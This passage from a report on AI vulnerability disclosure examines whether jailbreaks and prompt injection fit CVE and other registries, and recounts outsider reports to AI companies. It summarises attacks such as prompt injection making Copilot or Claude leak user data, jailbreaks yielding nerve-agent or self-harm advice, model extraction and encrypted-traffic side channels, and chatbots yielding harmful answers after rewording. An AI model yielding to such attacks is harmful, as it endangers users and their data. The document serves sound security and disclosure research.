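3. If the problem is already public and the authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a root decides for itself and can have another authority assign the identifier. If the problem is still private and the authority denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to use a dispute procedure.
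4. The authority publishes a record that names a product, describes the problem and its type, and links to a public source.

A developer therefore decides first, but its decision may not be final. The 2026 revision also requires authorities to offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict assigning or publishing it. An authority that doesn't do so loses its right to decide first. This could help researchers who can only report flaws to a company through a bounty program with strict confidentiality rules.

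The program's definition of a vulnerability refers to harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also to conditions or behaviors that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy." This is very close to how the March 2025 proposal defines a flaw, except that a flaw can violate any kind of policy.

Flaws in hosted services are eligible for CVE records. If the affected product runs only on its maker's servers, the record must be tagged to show this, because customers have nothing to install. Makers still have a lot of discretion. OpenAI, a numbering authority for its own products, generally assigns identifiers for flaws in software it distributes but not for those on its servers. It could therefore fix a serious flaw in ChatGPT without creating a CVE record. If the finder published the flaw, though, a root would have to consider whether it deserved an identifier.

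### Why a model's behavior fits badly

A CVE record lists versions of a product as affected, unaffected or unknown. None of these labels describes a model that gives a dangerous answer only occasionally. An unannounced retraining could also make an accurate record wrong. The CVE rules make retraining easier to handle by letting the authorities that assign identifiers specify a product by date. They also tell these authorities to assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists.

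Flaws that affect several models are harder to record. Products that share vulnerable code share one identifier, but each product should get its own if the code isn't shared or the authority is unsure. Kuszmar's jailbreak worked on eight services, and outsiders had no way to know whether the models behind them had a common defect. The jailbreak might therefore have needed eight identifiers if it had qualified.

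Reworded jailbreaks should create fewer duplicate records than this suggests. The rules give two problems separate identifiers only if developers can fix them independently, and an authority that can't tell whether they can should assign a single identifier. Many rewordings of one jailbreak could therefore share a record.

Two other provisions are much harder for jailbreaks to satisfy. Authorities should not count behavior without a security impact as a vulnerability, which excludes the biased image generator and the invented court cases. They also should not count a way around "inherently imperfect detection." For example, an antivirus program is not vulnerable just because it misses a malicious file that someone has disguised. The rule does not mention AI, but a developer could easily argue that a model's refusals and output filters are imperfect detection too.

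There are exceptions when a technique is fundamentally ineffective or when a company's implementation of it has a specific vulnerability. A safety filter that crashed on long messages and then let everything through would be a good candidate for an identifier. The nerve-agent jailbreak probably wouldn't be, if it worked only through clever wording.

The rules still leave developers room to list jailbreaks. Other authorities should normally accept a supplier's decision that its own product has a vulnerability, and an authority that can't reach a clear decision should lean toward assigning an identifier. OpenAI, however, excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy in advance.

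### The CVE Program's position on AI

CVE numbering authorities may not refuse an identifier merely because a product uses AI. The CVE program adopted this principle of treating all technologies alike in 2024, according to *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of its podcast We Speak CVE. The principle doesn't settle which failures of AI products are vulnerabilities.

An AI working group has been trying to settle whether CVE should accept AI model flaws. The group grew out of a few informal meetings, and in August 2024 board members were still asking whether they should have voted on it (CVE Program, 2024). By January 2025 its members were drafting a position on AI-related identifiers for the board to review (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). They had also surveyed themselves on which cases deserved an identifier, and the results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE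 Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2025).

The group published a blog post in February 2025, and by October it had drafted a playbook for organizations that release AI products. According to the CVE Program's minutes of October 1, the playbook covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. Its drafters stressed that most problems arise in the applications built around models. Board members discussed whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, but there was no sign of a published version by early December 2026.

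According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, one of the group's early conclusions was that a prompt injection generally should not receive an identifier if it merely gets past a detector, but can if it produces a conventional security weakness, such as exposing personal data. Google and Microsoft make the same distinction when deciding which AI reports to pay for.

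The CVE Program's written rules have changed little on this point. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), which took effect that May, mainly clarified how to treat products that no longer receive support. The August 2026 revision reworded the provision on imperfect detection. None of the changes listed for either version mentions AI.

By 2026 the program was paying more attention to AI as a tool for finding ordinary bugs. The CVE Program (2026) reports that more than 700 people registered for its July forum on the subject. Participants described duplicate reports, false positives and growing backlogs, and survey comments mentioned risks such as prompt attacks. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month pilot that would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to bugs their systems find in other people's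 software. The pilot has no provision for flaws in the companies' own models.

Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority on July 28, 2026, with a scope that includes its services as well as its software, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. The scope defines which products Anthropic covers but doesn't settle whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in one of them. TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body with an AI safety arm, also became an authority, but initially only for its own software tools.

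### AI flaws already in the list

The AI flaws that fit most easily into CVE are bugs in the software that runs models. Keller notes that Triton, NVIDIA's program for serving models to users, has had several CVE entries with ordinary patches. Like bugs in any other server software, these bugs occur in specific versions and have a supplier who can repair them.

Prompt injection can also fit this pattern. CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists three ranges of affected versions in its record of the flaw, so an administrator could check which version she had and upgrade.

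A record from August 2026 concerns a set of Amazon tools for building AI agents. A crafted prompt might bypass the step where a person approves code before it runs. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, on a public site that republishes CVE records, advises users to upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later. The flaw involves a model following a bad instruction, but Amazon repaired the approval step in its software.

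The Microsoft 365 Copilot case, CVE-2025-32711, fits the format even less well. The record carries the hosted-service tag and gives no version number. According to GCVE (2025), the flaw let an unauthorized attacker use "AI command injection" to disclose information over a network. Microsoft assigned the identifier and published the record on June 11, 2025. CISA's assessment three days later listed no known exploitation. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

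Customers could not patch Copilot themselves, so the record mainly served to tell them that the problem had existed. Microsoft issued a similar record in October 2025 for an information-disclosure flaw in Copilot for Word, which GCVE (2025) republished. These cases weaken the argument that an identifier is pointless without a version number or an action for users to take. They do not help someone seeking an identifier for a jailbreak, because both flaws exposed information to an unauthorized attacker.

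The classification of AI flaws is also unsettled. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a companion list that sorts vulnerabilities by their underlying cause, has a category for prompt injection that includes the GitLab and Amazon flaws but not the Copilot flaw. INCIBE's copy of the Copilot record puts the flaw under command injection, while the current record uses a broader category for injection attacks, so a search limited to prompt injection would miss it. According to the prompt-injection entry that CIRCL reproduces, jailbreaking may also have a different root cause and need another category.

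Entries about a model's behavior itself are much harder to find. CVE-2019-20634, for Proofpoint's email filter, comes close. Attackers could collect the scores the filter gave to messages, use them to build a copy of its model, and learn from the copy how to write malicious emails that scored well. The weakness lay partly in what the model had learned and partly in Proofpoint's decision to reveal the scores. Even this flaw had a clear security impact, because the product's purpose was to stop attacks.

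There is no agreed count of AI entries, because the number depends on what one includes. Fluency Security (2025), a security software vendor, found only four AI-related records for 2024, all involving prompt injection, and 13 for 2025 by the time it wrote. A count that included every bug in AI libraries would be far higher. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) addresses this by separating problems in the AI supply chain from attacks on AI itself. By any definition, AI entries are a small part of the CVE list, which held about 327,000 records in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

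### The other lists

The National Vulnerability Database covers the same AI flaws as the CVE list. NIST adds analysis to CVE records after they are published, so a jailbreak without a CVE identifier doesn't get an entry.

CERT/CC is more flexible because it can publish a notice about a technique without tying it to one product. In 2020 it warned that a class of machine-learning classifiers was vulnerable to inputs designed to be misclassified. Its 2025 notice on Kuszmar's jailbreak covered several vendors in one document and gave each space to respond, which suits a shared flaw better than eight separate records. But CERT/CC's notices, like its reporting form, are for vulnerabilities.

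Keller recommends that security teams use the categories in MITRE's ATLAS to label problems that have no CVE identifier. In December 2024, a speaker told the CVE working group about the ATLAS project's work with NATO and CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (CVE Program, 2024). ATLAS helps defenders understand how attackers operate, but it is less useful to a developer who needs to know which model had the problem.

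AVID is the most natural place to list a flaw that hasn't harmed anyone and involves no attacker, such as the biased image generator. Its taxonomy covers failures at different stages of an AI system's development, but listing a flaw there doesn't oblige anyone to respond.

The AI Incident Database is the best-known list outside security, and researchers such as Piao and colleagues use it to study patterns of harm. It relies heavily on news reports, so it is a good record of public failures but may miss flaws that testers find privately.

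### Should model flaws go into CVE?

Supporters of listing AI model flaws point to the systems that already depend on CVE. Keller argues that, without a common registry, findings scatter across blogs and advisories, where suppliers give the same problem different names. Security teams then struggle to recognize duplicates or decide what to handle first, and their scanners lack the information needed to detect the flaws. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also favors building new AI vulnerability standards into trusted frameworks such as CVE. The practical problem is real, though Zafran and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products and would benefit if customers could track more flaws.

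NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues the opposite, using two tests. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks model flaws almost never meet either test. Any model can be jailbroken or made to reveal something about its training data, so a record for each one would repeat a general warning.

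NVIDIA compares this to an attacker extracting a database's contents through a badly written website. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the website that let the attacker query it. Likewise, NVIDIA would assign a CVE to an application that fails to control who can query a model or fails to catch malicious inputs.

The comparison works well for Copilot, where the harm came from connecting a model to private files. It is less convincing when the fault is in a model that a thousand applications use. The application makers can add filters but can't retrain the model, and giving each application its own identifier would create far more records than giving one to the model. Some jailbreaks are also specific to one model or safeguard, so NVIDIA's second question will sometimes have a different answer.

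NVIDIA allows one exception, for model files deliberately poisoned so that a hidden trigger changes their behavior. Such a file is a distinct object that users can stop using. Even then, NVIDIA would often prefer to handle the problem by checking where files came from. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in not having CVEs assigned to them, though its proposal would assign CVEs to software instead, which NVIDIA also makes.

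The argument about overload has become stronger since NVIDIA made it. Numbering authorities were struggling in 2026 with the volume of reports about conventional bugs, and many businesses treat a critical CVE as urgent. If hundreds of CVE records were for jailbreaks in hosted chatbots, staff would spend time on tickets they could do nothing about. This is a good reason to keep most jailbreaks out of CVE, but it doesn't justify leaving them without any public identifier.

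A separate list for AI flaws could describe how often a flaw occurs and what policy it breaches, details that CVE records capture poorly. But the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has existed for years without becoming a standard tool for developers or buyers, so a better format is probably not enough to get a list widely used. The House bill on AI flaw reporting could at least give such a list official backing.

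### What a flaw needs to be listed

For a CVE identifier, a flaw needs an identifiable product that has been available to the public, a way to exploit it that breaches security, and an authority or root that accepts this. Someone must also disclose it publicly, because an authority has to withdraw an identifier if nobody does. Here is how the lists would probably treat five flaws:

| Flaw | CVE and National Vulnerability Database | Other likely places |
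|---|---|---|
| A bug in an AI library lets an attacker run code | Yes | CERT/CC, if several vendors need to coordinate |
| Hidden instructions make a hosted assistant leak a user's files | Yes, but the maker may choose not to assign an identifier | CERT/CC or AVID; ATLAS if someone has carried out the attack |
| A tester's jailbreak produces nerve-agent instructions | Probably not | AVID; CERT/CC, especially if it works on several companies' models |
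| An image generator draws nearly every surgeon as a man | No | AVID or the AI Incident Database |
| A lawyer files a brief with court cases that a chatbot invented | No | The AI Incident Database |

Almost every flaw that a researcher is free to publish therefore has a list that might accept it. But for flaws without a security impact, none of those lists is nearly as well integrated into companies' everyday tools as CVE.

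Some flaws never appear on any public list. A researcher who finds a jailbreak under a bounty's non-disclosure agreement can't list it without the company's permission, even after it is fixed. If a company fixes a flaw on its own servers without announcing it, there may also be no record. The CVE rules advise against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never public, so a flaw in an unreleased model, like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack, would normally be left off the CVE list however much damage it did.

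## Case reports: what happened when outsiders reported flaws

In the best-documented cases, outsiders who reported security or privacy flaws in AI systems usually got a fix from at least some of the companies they told, but researchers who reported that chatbots were giving suicide advice got automated replies. A standard reporting form would have changed little in most of these cases. The reporters had good evidence, but often nobody at the company considered the flaw theirs to fix or had a duty to answer.

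These cases favor skilled, persistent researchers with dramatic findings. They also rely mostly on the researchers' own accounts, because companies rarely publish their side.

### Invisible characters in language systems

Nicholas Boucher, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and his colleagues found that hidden or lookalike characters in a text could mislead a language system without a human reader noticing. Such characters could get hate speech past a filter or cause a mistranslation. The team reported the flaw to four suppliers of such systems and proposed several defenses. They wrote to contacts at the companies because they didn't expect bug bounty programs to accept flaws in machine learning.

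*Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) reports that almost nothing had changed more than two years later. Only Google appeared to have acted, and its translation service still had one of the weaknesses. *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that Microsoft was working on a fix.

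In 2021 the researchers found that similar tricks could hide malicious code from people reviewing software. They called this flaw Trojan Source, and the makers of software tools responded much better.

| | Language systems | Software tools |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients before publication | 4 | 19 |
| Route | Contacts at the companies | Bounty platforms, web forms and email, then CERT/CC |
| Bounties | None sought | Five, totaling $11,232 |
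| Result | Only Google had made a change after two years | Most teams acted, many of them by the publication date, 99 days after the first report |

*Talking Trojan* (2022), an analysis of the second disclosure, treats it as a natural experiment in how different organizations respond. The two disclosures are harder to compare with each other, because the code flaw also got far more press coverage. Boucher suggests other reasons for the difference: retraining a large model is slow and expensive, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches, and security and machine-learning teams may each expect the other to act. The difficulty of retraining can't be the whole explanation, because one proposed defense, cleaning up the text before it reaches the model, needs no retraining.

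Even the software disclosure took a lot of persistence. Staff at the outsourced bounty platforms often replied within hours, but they closed many reports as harmless because the flaw didn't resemble the bugs they knew. The researchers usually got further when they asked for one of the company's own employees to review the report, or wrote to someone they already knew there. Two of the five companies that paid a bounty had at first refused. Answering questions from only 13 recipients took several weeks of full-time work.

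The researchers brought in CERT/CC about halfway through. It accepted the case the same day, gave the recipients a shared message board and added more vendors. But companies typically don't pay for flaws reported through a coordinator, so a researcher who wants a bounty has a reason to delay telling one. Boucher recommends that bounty programs reward coordinated reports too. Telling more people also had a drawback, because two recipients experimented with the technique in public before the agreed date.

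For the language systems, broadening the scope of bounty programs might have helped most. If a program had accepted the report, a particular team would have had to decide what to do with it. A coordinator could have set a deadline and brought the security and machine-learning teams into one discussion, but still might not have persuaded them. Oracle, which maintains the programming language Java, closed the Trojan Source report as "Not a Bug" because it thought code-review tools should handle the problem. A standard form would have added little, since the suppliers already had an explanation of the flaw and several possible fixes.

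### Extracting training data and parts of models

Reports of data and model extraction went more smoothly. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorized in training, including personal information. The researchers matched the model's output against a large dataset and searched the web by hand for 500 suspicious passages, which made it hard for OpenAI to dismiss the finding as a hallucination. They thank the company for working with them to mitigate the flaw. The problem may remain, because a developer can block an attack without removing the memorized text from the model.

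In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover part of a commercial model by sending it queries. Before publishing, they worked with the makers of every affected product to put mitigations in place. They also sent advance copies of the paper to other companies whose products might have the flaw, even where they couldn't confirm that the attack worked. A separate group discovered the same flaw at about the same time, which supports the Carlini team's view that keeping quiet wouldn't have kept it secret.

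Neither a reporting form nor a broader scope would have improved these outcomes much. Companies have an interest in stopping people from copying their models, and nearly all the vendors that take a position on model extraction accept reports of it. Carlini's team also did most of a coordinator's work themselves. A less experienced group might not have known whom to contact, and a coordinator could have helped them considerably.

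### Flaws shared by many companies

Companies responded unevenly to the same report of a privacy flaw in 2025. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as they generate it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these patterns to guess a conversation's topic. An internet provider or a government could do the same without breaking the encryption.

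The two Microsoft researchers tested 28 models with questions about money laundering. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20% of the conversations on this topic with no false alarms, even if only about one in 10,000 conversations were about it.

McDonald and Bar Or started notifying companies in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October, while others declined or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or say they notified 28 providers, but their results cover 28 models from 11 providers, so they may have been counting models.

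The fixes reduce the risk but don't remove it. When Microsoft added random padding to one model's messages, the attack's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect detection. McDonald and Bar Or thought this was probably enough to make the current attack impractical. Google and Amazon had less to fix because the attack worked considerably less well on their models.

A coordinator could have saved the researchers from approaching each company and connected companies that had a working fix with those that didn't, but it couldn't have made the companies without a fix act. Scope was probably not the obstacle, since a leak of private information to an eavesdropper is a conventional security problem.

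Kuszmar's two jailbreaks are better evidence of what a coordinator can do. He had struggled to report the first, the ChatGPT jailbreak, to OpenAI. CERT/CC notified the company on December 16, 2024, and published its notice 45 days later. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes reproducing the jailbreak several times. ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC listed the flaw as mitigated and quoted an OpenAI spokesperson thanking it for the disclosure, but did not explain what OpenAI had changed.

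CERT/CC achieved less with the jailbreak that worked on eight services. It got Kuszmar's findings to the companies and onto the public record, but only DeepSeek made a statement, so most of the companies did not explain what they would do. Microsoft has no entry in CERT/CC's notice, although Copilot is listed there as affected. CERT/CC also rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, which gave companies little reason to hurry, though it warned that a weakness shared by so many services increases the risk.

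### A security flaw mistaken for a safety issue

On October 25, 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw in Claude to Anthropic through HackerOne. Hidden instructions in a document could make Claude send a user's private data, such as a past conversation, to an attacker's account. The report was closed an hour later as out of scope because it was deemed a model safety issue, according to *Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

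Rehberger disagreed and published his finding but left out the exact text needed to repeat the attack. By October 30, Anthropic had told him that such flaws were in scope and that closing his report had been a process error. SecurityWeek also reports that the reversal came after publication. Publicity may have prompted it, though Anthropic could have found the error on its own. Rehberger's update doesn't mention a fix.

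Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could send data to malicious outsiders. It advised users to watch Claude, stop it if necessary, and report problems with the thumbs-down button. That advice may have made the flaw look like a known limitation. But Rehberger had identified a specific weakness in the default network settings, and he suggested fixing it by letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

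Anthropic's rules already covered the flaw, so broader rules weren't strictly necessary. But they would have made the mistake less likely, because calling the report a safety issue would no longer have been a reason to close it. A standard form with a question about whether an attacker could harm another user might also have helped, since the answer would have made the security problem hard to miss. The flaw was in one company's product, so a coordinator was unnecessary.

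### Safety reports that nobody answered

Annika Marie Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University could not argue as easily as Rehberger that they had found a security flaw. In 2025 they found that several leading chatbots gave detailed advice on suicide and self-harm to a user who had expressed suicidal intent. The chatbots refused at first but complied after slight changes to the request. A fifth product, Pi, kept refusing.

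Northeastern University researchers contacted OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity several times but received only automated acknowledgments, according to the university's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions* (2025). OpenAI did respond to a reporter. A spokesperson said the company was working with mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to vulnerable users, according to The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025).

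In 2026 the same team tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions. Most of the models now resisted repeated attempts to get advice on suicide and self-harm, but they did much worse on other subjects, such as eating disorders and drug use. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81% on sensitive mental health questions. The researchers again tried repeatedly to contact the companies and got no response, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*.

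The 2025 report may have contributed to the better safeguards, but there is no evidence that it did. Other pressures were much stronger. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and several more lawsuits followed. The improvement is incomplete. The research group Transluce found that a model may urge a user to seek help and supply harmful material in the same response, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

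Italian researchers had a similar experience in late 2025 with a jailbreak based on poetry. They alerted all the companies involved before publishing and offered them the full dataset, which was more evidence than any standard form would request. When Euronews (2025) covered the study on December 1, only Anthropic had responded, saying it was reviewing the work.

A broader scope with a promise to reply would have had the best chance of helping Schoene and Canca. Longpre and Appel gave bad mental health advice as an example of the harm that flaws already cause. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also published policies on how their chatbots should handle suicide and self-harm, so the 2025 finding clearly counts as a flaw. Those policies don't explicitly cover many of the other conditions, so a reporter would have to rely on an implicit policy for them.

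A coordinator might have helped with the Northeastern researchers' 2025 finding. Like Kuszmar's jailbreaks, which CERT/CC had accepted as vulnerabilities, it was a way around a chatbot's refusals. The 2026 findings would have been harder to classify as vulnerabilities, because the team sometimes got harmful answers just by asking.

Even with a good reporting channel, a company might have decided not to change some of the behavior. Canca accepts that people can have legitimate reasons to ask about suicide methods. The researchers acknowledge that the information is available elsewhere, but they argue that doctors, journalists and Google's search engine handle it with more care, and that even a delay can save the life of someone in a brief crisis. A company could disagree, but the researchers would know why and could answer the objection or take their evidence elsewhere.

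### Company figures on reports

None of the developers in these cases appears to publish regular totals of the flaw reports it receives, accepts and fixes. Google came closest, with figures for the first year of its generative AI bounty program. That program excluded jailbreaks, so the figures don't show how Google handled reports of harmful answers.

Companies can produce numbers on sensitive subjects when they choose to. OpenAI has estimated that about a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It could also publish how many outsiders report bad answers to such messages, how many of them get a reply from a person, and how many of their reports lead to a change.

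Without those figures, it is hard to know whether the silence Schoene and Canca met is typical, or whether AI companies handle reports worse than other software companies. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who look for ordinary software bugs also complained of slow responses, disputes over severity and little feedback.
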